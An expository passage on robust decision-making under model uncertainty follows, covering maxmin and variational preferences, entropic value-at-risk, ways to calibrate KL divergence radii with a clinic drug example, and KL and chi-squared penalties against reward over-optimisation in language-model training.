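Economists arrived at the same rules by asking what a reasonable person's preferences should look like. Standard expected utility theory relies on an axiom called independence: if you prefer f to g, you should still prefer f when you mix each with a third option h at the same known odds. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened this axiom. Hansen and Sargent explain that the pair kept it only where h carries known odds, and added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which if you are indifferent between two options, you like a known mixture of them at least as much as either one.

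For example, one bet might pay out if drug B is better than drug A, and another if A is better. Someone with little idea of the odds may be indifferent between the two. She may well prefer to toss a coin to decide which bet to take, because that gives her a chance of exactly one half of winning whichever drug is better. Together with some standard conditions, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms lead to the maxmin rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions and chooses the highest.

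A rule that compares only single drugs can miss a mixture with a better worst case. With κ = 1, A's worst-case value is 0.90 and B's is 0.80. If the clinic gives B to a random 18% of patients and A to the rest, the average score has a mean of 1.054 and a standard deviation of about 0.122, so its worst-case value is 0.93. This is higher than for either drug alone because the adversary has to divide one budget between two independent posteriors.

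The axioms do not determine which distributions belong in the set. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, called this a potentially unattractive feature for applied work, and built the set as a KL ball around one trusted model. They also gave conditions under which a robust choice is the best choice for an ordinary Bayesian who holds the adversary's worst-case beliefs. The clinic's mixture is such a choice, since the worst-case beliefs for it put both drugs at about 0.93.

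Economists call ranking actions by their worst case "constraint preferences" when the divergence from the reference model is capped, and "multiplier preferences" when it is penalised instead. Both are variational preferences, in which an adversary chooses the distribution that minimises expected utility plus a penalty that depends on the distribution. The penalty is zero up to the cap and infinite beyond it for constraint preferences, and proportional to the divergence for multiplier preferences.

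The priced rule violates even the weakened independence axiom of Gilboa and Schmeidler, for the same reason that it is sensitive to units. At β = 0.3 the rule ranks A above B, by 0.98 to 0.88. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the patient gets the drug or a dummy treatment known to score exactly 0. This halves both means and both standard deviations, and the rule then ranks B above A, by 0.55 to 0.50. The axiom rules out this reversal, but variational preferences allow it.

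Ranking options by −β log E[exp(−r/β)] can also be interpreted without an adversary. Hansen and Sargent point out that it gives the same order as ranking them by the expected value of −exp(−r/β), an ordinary utility function that flattens as rewards rise. A person's choices under a fixed β therefore can't show whether she distrusts her model, or trusts it and dislikes risk. Expected utility theorists can accept the rule under this interpretation, but to someone who cares only about average reward, it then looks like a change of goal.

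The penalty depends on what the reference model describes. Hansen and Sargent separate doubts about the prior, meaning the probabilities given to different true averages, from doubts about how individual outcomes vary around a known average. The LCB rule concerns only doubts about the prior. If the adversary could distort the next patient's score, each drug's variance would also include the variance of 1 between patients. The standard deviations would become about 1.005 for A and 1.118 for B, and the capped rule would switch to A only once κ exceeded about 2.65. More data would remove little of that penalty.

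### Entropic value-at-risk

In finance, the capped worst case is called entropic value-at-risk. Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) as a measure of how bad a loss could be. *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (Delbaen, 2015) restates it for rewards as the lowest expected reward over all distributions whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most −ln α, for a level α between 0 and 1. A radius of ρ therefore corresponds to α = e^(−ρ).

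The level α is also a probability, which ties the worst case back to confidence bounds. By Chernoff's inequality, the chance under P that r is at or below some value x is at most exp(x/β) E_P[exp(−r/β)], for any positive β. Setting that limit equal to α and solving for x gives

x = −β log E_P[exp(−r/β)] − βρ,

which is the priced score minus the price times the radius. The highest x over all β is the capped worst case. So, if the reference model is right, the true average lies below the worst-case value with probability at most e^(−ρ).

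| Radius ρ | κ = √(2ρ) | Limit on the probability, e^(−ρ) | Actual probability for a normal P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.023 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 0.011 | 0.0013 |

The limit is loose for a normal distribution because it has to hold for distributions of every shape. At α = 0.05, the entropic value-at-risk of a normal distribution is 2.45 standard deviations below the mean, while the fifth percentile is 1.64 below.

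The formula for x also simplifies computation, because it replaces a search over distributions with a search over the single number β. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses it at every step of a robust form of value iteration, where the adversary may distort the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

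Subtracting κσ with κ = √(2ρ) gives the exact worst case only when the reference model is normal. *Properties of the Entropic Risk Measure EVaR in Relation to Selected Distributions* (Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact value for several other distributions, including the Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. At a radius of ρ = 2, the worst case for the Laplace is 2.66 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2 for the normal.

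Heavier tails can still make the worst case infinite. Mishura and colleagues note that the measure does not apply where the moment-generating function, the average of an exponential of the outcome, does not exist, which can easily happen in practice. The clinic's posteriors are normal because the example took the scatter between patients as known. If the statistician had to estimate the scatter from the same records, a standard analysis would give her Student's t-distributions, whose tails are so heavy that E[exp(−r/β)] is infinite for every β. Even a tiny KL ball would then contain distributions with arbitrarily low means for both A and B, so the exact rule couldn't rank the two. Subtracting κσ would still give a finite score, but that score would no longer be the worst case. The problem disappears if the scores have a known minimum.

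### One formula for reward-model ensembles

Developers have recently used the penalty formula to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to score answers as a stand-in for human judgement, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Because reward models make mistakes, some developers train several, called an ensemble, and measure uncertainty by how much the models' scores differ. They then need a way to combine the scores.

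Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, looked at three rules in use: take the mean, take the minimum, or take the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They treat an answer's reward as a random quantity whose distribution the ensemble approximates, and let an adversary distort that distribution at a price β. This gives −β log E[exp(−r/β)] again. As β grows without limit, distortion becomes unaffordable and the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, distortion costs nothing and the formula approaches the minimum. For values in between, it expands into a series,

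μ − σ²/(2β) + m₃/(6β²) − …,

where m₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the long tail is on the high side. Stopping after the variance term gives the third rule, with a multiple of 1/(2β). For a normal distribution the later terms are all zero.

Cutting the series short can cause large errors when the distribution isn't normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and the other two score it at 0, so the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. At β = 1, the full formula gives 0.70 and the variance rule gives 0.72, which are close. At β = 0.05, the full formula gives 0.08, but the variance rule gives −0.8, far below the lowest score from any model. No reweighting of the ten scores could produce an average that low, as Hahami and colleagues point out for an ensemble split in the same proportions.

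They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score and its higher-order terms are hard to estimate. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five reward models.

The other proposal is a way to set the multiple without tuning it by hand. Training already penalises the language model's KL divergence from its starting policy, which is separate from the adversary's KL divergence and has a different rationale. Hahami and colleagues give both penalties the same coefficient, which fixes the multiple at 1/(2β). But they say that the two coefficients play distinct roles and need not be equal, so this is a convenient default that the derivation doesn't require.

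The same paper also shows how uncertainty can produce a bonus instead of a penalty. One Bayesian treatment of language-model training uses exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal. Averaging over the uncertain reward then gives +β log E[exp(r/β)], which for a normal distribution is μ + σ²/(2β). This differs from the penalised formula only in sign. Treating uncertainty about rewards consistently is therefore not enough to produce the penalty, which appears only if one also includes the adversary.

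### Chances of a large gain

Standard deviation counts variation above the mean as well as below it, so the LCB rule can penalise an option because it might turn out very good. For example, a gamble with a 1% chance of 100 and otherwise 0 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95. At κ = 1 it scores −8.95, so the rule ranks it below a certain 0, even though its outcome is never less than 0. The variance rule makes the same mistake when the weight on divergence from the reference model is below about 49.5.

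The exact KL worst case never values the gamble below a guaranteed 0. The worst the adversary can do is remove the 1% chance of winning, which takes a divergence of only −log 0.99, or about 0.01. For any radius at or above that, the worst-case value is exactly 0, so the gamble ties with a guaranteed 0. This follows from Delbaen's result that an event's worst-case probability is zero whenever its original probability is at most 1 − α, which is 0.39 at ρ = 0.5.

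It is still odd for a free lottery ticket to tie with no ticket. The exact penalised formula always gives the gamble a positive score, about 0.10 at β = 10. The tie is also specific to distributions that concentrate probability on individual outcomes. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, report that entropic value-at-risk is strictly monotone for all continuous distributions, so improving an option's outcomes always improves its ranking.

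The standard-deviation rule is too lenient on the mirror image of the gamble, a 1% chance of −100 and otherwise 0. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is again 9.95, so the score at κ = 1 is −10.95. But with a radius of 0.5, the adversary can raise the probability of the loss from 1% to about 22%, which makes the exact worst case about −22. The rule therefore penalises rare gains far too heavily and captures only about half of the worst case for rare losses.

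Limiting scores to the possible range, as pessimistic value iteration does, corrects the first error by raising −8.95 to 0, but it doesn't correct the second.

### Outcomes the reference model rules out

KL divergence involves the ratio Q(r)/P(r), which is infinite if Q gives some probability to an outcome that has none under P. No KL ball, however large, contains such a Q. A normal posterior avoids this problem because it gives every range of values some probability, but a model built from observed frequencies may not. If none of the four patients on drug B had a severe reaction, and the clinic's model copies the frequencies in its records, then severe reactions have probability zero for B, and the worst case over any KL ball excludes them.

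Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, tested this on a small example with a disaster that had zero probability under the reference model. When they increased the loss from the disaster from 50 to 1000, entropic value-at-risk did not change. They argue that this insensitivity gets worse as a system learns, because its model concentrates on what it has observed and excludes rare disasters just as it becomes confident.

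They replace the KL ball with one based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Under this measure, a distribution that gives some probability to a disaster the model rules out is far from the model, but not infinitely far. In the same test, their measure changed by 807.5. Someone has to specify the distances between outcomes, such as how far "mild rash" is from "organ failure", and the answer depends on them.

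For small radii, the Wasserstein penalty is the radius times the steepest change in value per unit of distance. This rate can be the same for every action, and then the penalty doesn't affect the choice. In one of Ganguly and Křetínský's examples, an agent must either sprint across a bridge that may be deadly or crawl across safely for less reward than a successful sprint. The penalties on the two actions cancel, so the agent switches to sprinting once it is 98.3% sure the bridge is safe, just as it would with no penalty.

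Hansen and colleagues deliberately exclude outcomes to which the reference model gives zero probability. They want to guard against models that would be hard to tell apart from the reference model with limited data, and a single occurrence of such an outcome would reveal the difference at once. This restriction is reasonable for a central bank revising its forecasts, but much less so when the first occurrence is the harm one wanted to avoid.

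A simpler remedy is to keep the KL ball and give every conceivable outcome some small probability in the reference model. An adversary with a radius of 0.5 can raise the probability of a severe reaction from one in a thousand to about 13%, but it can't raise a probability of zero. The rule is therefore sensitive to the small probability chosen, which nobody can estimate well from four patients. Wang and colleagues show that once the radius ρ reaches −log of the smallest positive probability in the model, which is about 6.9 for one in a thousand, only the worst possible path counts and the remaining probabilities don't affect the decision.

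## How large a divergence to guard against

The divergence radius ρ determines the penalty, since κ = √(2ρ), but the decision-maker must still choose ρ. In their review *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2015) called calibrating the KL divergence an open problem. Some decision-makers set a confidence level, while others guard only against models that the data could not rule out, report the radius at which their decision would change, or start from the reward they need. These approaches give values of κ from below 1 to nearly 8.

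### Setting a confidence level

The most familiar approach is to choose a probability δ that the true average falls below the bound. For a normal posterior and δ = 0.05, the normal quantile gives κ = 1.645. The KL route sets the Chernoff limit e^(−ρ) equal to δ, which gives κ = √(2 ln 20), or about 2.45.

Someone who believes her posterior is normal and wants a bound that fails 5% of the time doesn't need the extra 0.8 standard deviations. At κ = 2.45, her bound fails 0.7% of the time.

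This method does not connect δ to what is at stake, and people usually pick it by convention. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) notes that many papers use sets of models that contain the true one with 90%, 95% or 99% probability. In its portfolio example, these levels gave solutions at the conservative end of the trade-off between performance and robustness.

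*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) tests this more sharply by comparing a plain rule, which treats the estimated model as true, with robust rules built to withstand the worst model in a 50% or a 95% confidence set. In the simulations, the true model was always a worst case, but its severity varied. The plain rule did better than both robust rules when the error was moderate. The 50% rule beat it only when the truth was worse than the worst case in a 20% set, and the 95% rule only at about the worst case in a 50% set. All the simulated errors were in the direction that the robust rules guard against, so errors in other directions would probably have favoured the plain rule even more.

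### Covering many options at once

As with the count-based penalty, κ has to rise when the bounds on many options must all hold at once. With δ = 0.1 and a normal posterior, κ is 1.28 for a single option. With 50 options, the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their separate chances (the standard union bound), so each may fail with probability 0.1/50 = 0.002. The KL route then gives κ = √(2 ln 500), or about 3.5. Part of that increase comes from the Chernoff limit, since the normal quantile for 0.002 is only 2.9.

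Covering many dimensions requires a much larger κ. Suppose a drug's benefit depends on 50 unknown effects, one for each of 50 patient characteristics, and each policy's value is a different weighted sum of those effects. The bound must hold for every possible weighting at once. Measured in posterior standard deviations, the squared distance between the true effects and their posterior means follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom. Its 90th percentile is 63.2, so κ is √63.2, or about 7.9.

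The same inflation occurs when a KL ball has to contain a whole distribution. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (Yan, Zhou and Guo, 2024) uses a classical result about an outcome with K possible values and N records. As N grows, 2N times the divergence of the true distribution from the recorded frequencies approaches a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With 51 possible values, a ball that contains the truth 90% of the time needs a radius of 63.2/(2N). For large N, the worst-case average in that ball is 7.9 standard errors below the recorded average, although a bound on the average alone needs only 1.28. The ball also protects the estimated probability of each outcome, which is unnecessary if only the average matters.

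Whether the 50 options need joint coverage depends on how much one trusts the posterior. If the prior is right, the chosen option's true average falls below a bound at κ = 1.28 with probability 0.1, however many other options there are, because the posterior already takes all the data into account. The union bound is for people who doubt the prior, and the clinic has reason to doubt a prior that assumes no existing knowledge, as the nine rare drugs showed.

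### Models that the data could not rule out

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, proposed guarding only against models that are hard to tell from the reference model with the data available. Suppose one of two equally likely models produced the data, and a statistician picks the one that fits better. The detection error probability is the chance that she picks the wrong one. It is one half for identical models and falls towards zero as the models diverge.

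For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and centres κ standard deviations apart, the best test is to pick the centre nearer the data. This picks the wrong centre when the data lands more than κ/2 standard deviations from the true centre, towards the other. The error rate is therefore Φ(−κ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An error rate of 20% gives κ = 1.68, and 10% gives κ = 2.56.

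In the clinic, an error rate of 20% means guarding against a fall of 0.84 in drug B's average, from 1.3 to 0.46. With scores from only four patients, a statistician would confuse those two averages one time in five. For drug A, which has 100 patients, a fall of 0.17 is just as easy to miss. Subtracting the same number of standard deviations from each drug's average therefore guards against errors that are equally hard to detect, which is one reason to measure the penalty in standard deviations.

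More observations make an error of a given size easier to detect. If a rival model shifts each observation by w standard deviations, then n observations separate the two models by κ = w√n. A fall of 0.84 in B's average goes unnoticed 20% of the time with four patients but only about 5% of the time with sixteen. To keep the error rate at 20% with sixteen patients, the clinic would have to guard against a fall half as large, 0.42. The penalty shrinks even though κ stays at 1.68, because the standard deviation of B's estimated average has halved.

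Some researchers measure the radius over the whole record and others per observation, which can cause confusion. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on asset prices, uses 235 quarters of US data. At an error rate of 10%, the shift is 0.167 standard deviations per quarter, so the divergence is 0.014 per quarter, or 3.28 over the whole record. With four times as much data at the same error rate, the quarterly divergence would be a quarter as large and the total would stay the same.

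The exact error is hard to compute for more complicated models, so Anderson and colleagues derived an upper bound on it. In the normal case with equal spreads, their bound is ½e^(−ρ/4). This bound is loose. For 200 quarters and a shift of 0.12 per quarter, it is 0.349, while the actual error is 0.198. Someone who set the bound to 20%, thinking it was the error rate, would get a κ of 2.7 instead of 1.7.

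Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, treat the two possible mistakes separately. They allow a 5% chance of rejecting the reference model when it is true, and count a rival as indistinguishable if the test would detect it less than 80% of the time. That gives κ = 2.48 and a radius of 3.08. They also point out that lowering the 80% to 50% gives the ordinary confidence bound, with κ = 1.645. Using a 95% confidence level therefore means accepting a 50% chance of missing the rival model.

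Their test is hypothetical and uses future data. They argue that the decision-maker has already used the past data to fit the reference model and shouldn't reuse it to decide how far to trust that model. If she expects the model's basic form to hold for T years, she guards against shifts of up to 2.48/√T standard deviations per year, or about 0.5 for 25 years. A long historical record doesn't shrink the set of rival models, which is an advantage when the future may differ from the past, but the method requires someone to guess T.

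Balter and Pelsser's threshold stays at 2.48 standard deviations in any number of dimensions, while the confidence approach gives 7.9 in 50 dimensions. Their threshold comes from a detection test, which compares the reference model with one specified rival. If that rival were 7.9 standard deviations away in a known direction, the test would be wrong less than once in 20,000 times. But when 50 effects are unknown, small errors in each direction add up, and the true values typically lie about √50, or 7.1, standard deviations from the posterior mean, so a radius set by the detection test will almost never contain them.

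The smaller radius is good enough for a policy fixed in advance, because only the error in that policy's own weighted sum affects its value. It is much less safe after a search over many policies, because the search tends to select weightings that line up with the errors. This is the optimizer's curse in 50 dimensions, and in the extreme case the chosen policy's value could be overestimated by all 7.1 standard deviations. An unrestricted search over all policies therefore needs the larger radius of 7.9.

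### What economists choose

Economists who use detection theory tend to work with error rates of roughly 10% to 20%. QuantEcon describes 10% as conservative. With 200 quarters of data, Anderson and colleagues judged that shifts a little below 0.2 per quarter were hard to detect and shifts of 0.4 were easy. A shift of 0.2 gives an error rate of 8% and a κ of 2.8, while a shift of 0.4 gives an error rate of 0.2% and a κ of 5.7. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (Hansen and Sargent, 2011) also applies detection theory to doubts about a prior over unobserved quantities, which is close to the clinic's situation.

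One advantage is that a detection error rate means the same thing in different models, unlike the divergence penalty β. The QuantEcon lecture compares two models of US consumption growth, one in which shocks are permanent and one in which consumption drifts back to a trend. Explaining the high returns on shares by risk aversion alone takes a coefficient of about 50 in the first model and 75 in the second, both of which critics find implausibly large. When economists instead attribute the returns to investors' doubts about the model, both models fit at almost the same detection error rate. Keeping β fixed across the two would have unintentionally changed how much error the investor fears.

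Anderson and colleagues admit that their test is too simple in some ways. It compares only two models, treats them as equally likely, and counts both kinds of mistake as equally serious. The last assumption is hard to defend in a clinic, since overlooking a harmful drug is usually worse than overlooking a small improvement.

A model can also be implausible even when the data can't rule it out. *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2016) opens with a remark by the statistician I. J. Good, who held in 1952 that planning for the worst case is reasonable only if the worst-case beliefs are themselves reasonable. At an error rate of 10%, the clinic guards against the possibility that B's average is only 0.02, meaning the drug does almost nothing. If B is a close chemical relative of A, a doctor may find that impossible to believe, and the extra width is then unnecessary.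 If a drug has no records, no test on the existing data can rule out any value for its average, so any limit on the radius has to come from the prior.

### Reporting where the decision flips

To avoid choosing a radius in advance, Watson and Holmes suggest finding the best action under the reference model, widening the ball until another action looks better, and reporting the radius at which that happens. The reader can then judge whether an error of that size is likely.

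For the clinic, the choice switches from B to A at a radius of 0.28, which corresponds to a detection error of 35%. B therefore remains the preferred choice only if the errors are so small that they would be hard to detect from the records.

That figure applies when the adversary can distort each drug's posterior separately. Watson and Holmes also consider a single distorted model under which the preferred action is no longer best. For A and B, the difference in averages has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.26, so the nearest such model has a divergence of 0.3²/(2 × 0.26), or 0.17. It lowers B's average to 1.01 and raises A's very slightly to the same value. The radius of 0.28 matters to someone who follows the worst-case rule, but 0.17 is more useful to someone who maximises expected value, because it measures how far her beliefs would have to move before she preferred A.

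A small flip radius isn't always alarming. Watson and Holmes applied the method to a fictitious choice between a public vaccination programme and the status quo, using a model with 28 uncertain parameters. The status quo had a slightly lower expected loss but much more variable losses, and a very small radius was enough to make vaccination the better choice. When they reweighted the simulated outcomes at random rather than adversarially, vaccination was never more likely than the status quo to be the better choice, even under large changes. The adversary puts extra weight on large losses, so it makes any action with variable losses look fragile.

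Their other example was breast-cancer screening. They compared 32 schedules, which differed in the age of the first screen and the interval between screens. The best schedule under the model started at age 59 and repeated every 15 months, but tiny changes to the model made a different schedule best. The choice hardly mattered, because similar schedules had almost the same expected loss. It therefore helps to report the flip radius together with the difference in reward at stake. A long list of options will nearly always contain one that is almost as good as the best, and guarding against a flip to that option is needless.

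Reporting the radius also leaves the reader to decide what counts as large. Watson and Holmes suggest a rough upper limit, the radius at which the distorted model puts 99% of its probability on 1% of the simulated outcomes. For a normal reference model this is κ = 4.7, a divergence few people would consider modest.

### Starting from an acceptable reward

Robust satisficing reverses the procedure: the decision-maker names an acceptable reward and looks for the action that can tolerate the most error while still meeting it. Yan and colleagues developed a version based on KL divergence. They state it for losses, and in terms of rewards it works as follows. For a target τ, find the action with the smallest number β such that, for every distribution Q,

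E_Q[r] ≥ τ − β KL(Q‖P).

They call this number the fragility, because it limits how fast the expected reward can fall below the target as the truth gets further from the reference model. This inequality holds at every distance, as long as the reference model gives some probability to whatever can happen, whereas a fixed ball gives no guarantee when the truth lies outside it.

The inequality holds exactly when the action's penalised score, which is μ − σ²/(2β) for a normal reference model, is at least τ. The smallest such β, the action's fragility, is σ²/(2(μ − τ)). With a target of 0.9, drug A is chosen because its fragility is 0.05 and B's is 0.31. The choice switches to B when the target rises above 0.9875, and above 1.0 A can't meet the target even if the reference model is exactly right.

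The 2017 study of calibration describes a simpler form, which takes the largest radius at which the worst-case reward still exceeds the target. For each drug, κ is then (μ − τ)/σ, and the rule picks the drug with the higher κ. With a target of 0.9, κ is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. For normal posteriors, this rule picks the option most likely to have a true average above the target. With a target of 0.95, it picks B, while Yan and colleagues' rule picks A.

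A target is often easier to discuss than a radius. A hospital may know that a drug has to improve scores by 0.9 to justify its side effects without knowing how large a KL divergence to guard against. But the method uses any expected reward above the target to guard against a larger divergence. With a target of 0.5, the implied κ is 5, far more than any plausible doubt about A requires. If B's posterior mean were 1.8, the clinic would still choose A at that target, even though B would have a 94% chance of being the better drug. The approach makes most sense when reward above the target has little value.

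### The widths side by side

The table converts each setting into a value of κ, the equivalent radius, and the error rate of the best test for distinguishing the reference model from one shifted by κ standard deviations.

| How the width is set | κ | ρ | Detection error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point at which B loses to A | 0.75 | 0.28 | 35% |
| Acceptable reward of 0.9, simpler form | 1.00 | 0.50 | 31% |
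| One option, δ = 0.1, normal quantile | 1.28 | 0.82 | 26% |
| One option, δ = 0.05, normal quantile | 1.645 | 1.35 | 21% |
| Detection error of 20% | 1.68 | 1.42 | 20% |
| One option, δ = 0.05, KL route | 2.45 | 3.00 | 11% |
| 5% false rejections, 80% power | 2.48 | 3.08 | 11% |
| Detection error of 10% | 2.56 | 3.28 | 10% |
| 50 options, δ = 0.1, union bound and KL route | 3.53 | 6.21 | 4% |
| 50 dimensions, δ = 0.1, chi-squared quantile | 7.95 | 31.6 | below 0.01% |

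The clinic chooses A at every value of κ above 0.75, so the methods' recommendations hardly differ here, even though their widths differ a lot. Their recommendations would differ if B's posterior mean were 1.8, because the choice would then switch at κ = 2. The ordinary 95% bound and the 20% detection rule would pick B, while the KL route and the 10% rule would pick A. No theorem establishes which method is right. For one or a few options, values between about 1.6 and 2.6 are all defensible, and higher values make sense mainly when the decision-maker has searched over many options or distrusts the prior.

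### Tuning κ on held-out data

Machine learning researchers usually set a number like κ by trying several values and seeing which works best on held-out data. In cross-validation, they repeat this with different parts of the data held out. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses a hypothesis test to determine which changes to the data the classifier has to withstand, and suggests cross-validation for choosing the parameter that controls how many changes pass the test.

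The 2017 study of calibration likewise considers choosing the robustness parameter that maximises an estimate of out-of-sample reward, but shows that tuning for average reward alone can miss a worthwhile reduction in variance. In its logistic regression example, raising the parameter above 0.2 further reduced the variance of out-of-sample reward with almost no effect on the average.

These methods work because any classifier can be scored on any held-out example whose correct label is known. That isn't possible in an offline decision problem. The clinic recorded how each patient responded to the drug they took, but nobody knows how that patient would have responded to the other one.

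If the clinic tunes κ on held-out records, it reintroduces the error that κ was meant to prevent. Suppose it holds out half of its records, which leaves two patients on B and 50 on A in each half. If B has the higher average in the first half, the clinic picks B with a small κ and A with a large one. To find out which κ did better, it has to compare the two drugs' held-out averages, which amounts to applying the greedy rule to half the data. If B's true average is 0.6 and A's is 1.0, the held-out comparison favours B 29% of the time, whereas the greedy rule on the full data would wrongly pick B only 22% of the time.

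The problem is worse for sequences of decisions. Suppose a promising course of treatment involves ten choices, and the recorded doctors made each of those choices half the time. Only about one patient in a thousand followed the whole course, so a held-out set of 1,000 patients would contain about one such patient. Researchers can estimate the course's value with a fitted model of how patients respond, but that estimate is least reliable for rarely recorded treatments, which are the ones the penalty is meant to handle.

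Tuning becomes more practical when one κ governs many similar decisions. A firm that sets prices for 400 products could choose the κ with the best average result across them. If each comparison were as noisy as the clinic's, with a standard deviation of 0.72, the average of 400 independent comparisons would have a standard deviation of only 0.036. This approach assumes that the uncertainty estimates are comparable across products and that the held-out records include every price the firm is considering, so it can't test prices the firm has never charged. A rare disaster will also probably be missing from both halves of the data.

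## The case for staying close to recorded behaviour

The LCB rule needs an uncertainty estimate for every action. A clinic with two drugs can get these estimates by counting the patients who took each drug, but counting rarely helps with a language model, because hardly any answer it could write appears in its data more than once. An alternative safeguard that needs no such estimates is to limit how far the new policy departs from a reference policy, either the behaviour that produced the data or a starting policy that people already trust. Reward estimates tend to be most accurate for actions the reference policy often takes, so a policy that stays close to it is less likely to favour actions whose rewards are overestimated.

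### Reweighting the reference policy

The usual version charges a price β for each unit of KL divergence from the reference policy π₀. The decision-maker chooses the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the estimated reward. The algebra is the same as for the adversary's exponential tilt, with the sign of the reward reversed, so the optimum is

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_π₀[exp(r/β)].

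The policy that maximises expected reward r minus a KL penalty of weight β is the reference policy π₀ with each action's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π₀ as a prior and the assumption that the policy is optimal as the evidence that updates it.

The clinic's doctors gave drug B to four of their 104 patients, so the reference policy chooses B about 4% of the time. With estimated rewards of 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B, the optimal KL-penalised policy gives B to 5% of patients at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.1 and 94% at β = 0.05. This calculation doesn't use the posterior standard deviations. If the clinic had 100 times as many records of each drug and the same averages, the LCB rule with κ = 2 would switch to B, but the KL-penalised policy would still give B to only 5% of patients at β = 1.

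KL(π‖π₀) compares two ways of behaving, whereas KL(Q‖P), the divergence that sets κ, compares two sets of beliefs about what an action is worth. Capping KL(π‖π₀) restricts the decision-maker's actions whatever she believes, while capping KL(Q‖P) limits how wrong her beliefs might be but leaves her free to take any action. Raising the penalty coefficient β on KL(π‖π₀) makes the choice more cautious, but raising it on KL(Q‖P) weakens the adversary and makes the choice bolder.

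### How closeness limits the effect of errors

Let Δ(a) be the size of the error in action a's estimated reward, and let w(a) = π(a)/π₀(a) be the factor by which the new policy changes that action's probability. The average error under the new policy is the average of wΔ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[Δ] = E_π₀[wΔ] ≤ √E_π₀[w²] × √E_π₀[Δ²].

The last factor is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. The factor before it equals √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. So

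average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under π₀.

The main argument for staying close to recorded behaviour is that it requires knowing only the root-mean-square error, a single number, rather than which actions have large errors. One can estimate this number by sampling actions from the reference policy and checking their true rewards.

For a policy that always takes the same action, 1 + χ² is one divided by that action's probability under the reference policy, which gives 26 for drug B and 1.04 for drug A. If the errors match the posterior standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1, the root-mean-square error over the recorded mix of patients is 0.139, and the bounds are 0.71 for B and 0.14 for A. Subtracting the bounds from the estimates gives scores of 0.59 for B and 0.86 for A, so the clinic would choose A. For single actions, the bound is inversely proportional to the square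 root of the number of records, like the count-based penalty. The two safeguards therefore nearly coincide here, but only because the reference policy also produced the data.

Developers of language models often use best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If no scores tie, this multiplies an answer's probability by N·u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. Integrating over u gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, and 1 + χ² = N²/(2N − 1). The table assumes a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

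| N | KL | 1 + χ² | Bound on average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 2.2 |

On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.71 gives very little protection, and a bound of 2.2 gives none. The average error reaches the bound only if the errors are concentrated on the highest-scoring answers in proportion to w. If every answer had an error of 0.1, the average error would stay at 0.1 for any N. But picking the highest score favours answers the reward model overrates (the optimizer's curse), so the actual average error can be well above 0.1.

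### Why KL can be too weak

A policy can have a small KL divergence and an enormous chi-squared divergence. Suppose it copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular answer, which the reference policy gives once in a trillion times. The KL divergence is only 0.22, about a third of the figure for best-of-4, but χ² is about 100 million. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 could overrate that answer by 100,000, which would raise the policy's average estimated reward by 1,000. If rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, the same answer can add at most 0.01 to the average error, so the danger depends on how large an error can be.

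Over-optimisation means raising a learned score so far that the quality it is meant to measure falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argued that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared, without a separate reward model. They changed one line of its objective to add a chi-squared penalty, and proved a guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage.

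That guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the answers in the data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out that this is often false, as when developers train small models on answers from larger proprietary ones whose probabilities they can't see. Barla and colleagues train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour answers that have a reasonable probability under all of them. This removes the assumption but brings back an uncertainty estimate in the form of disagreement between the policies.

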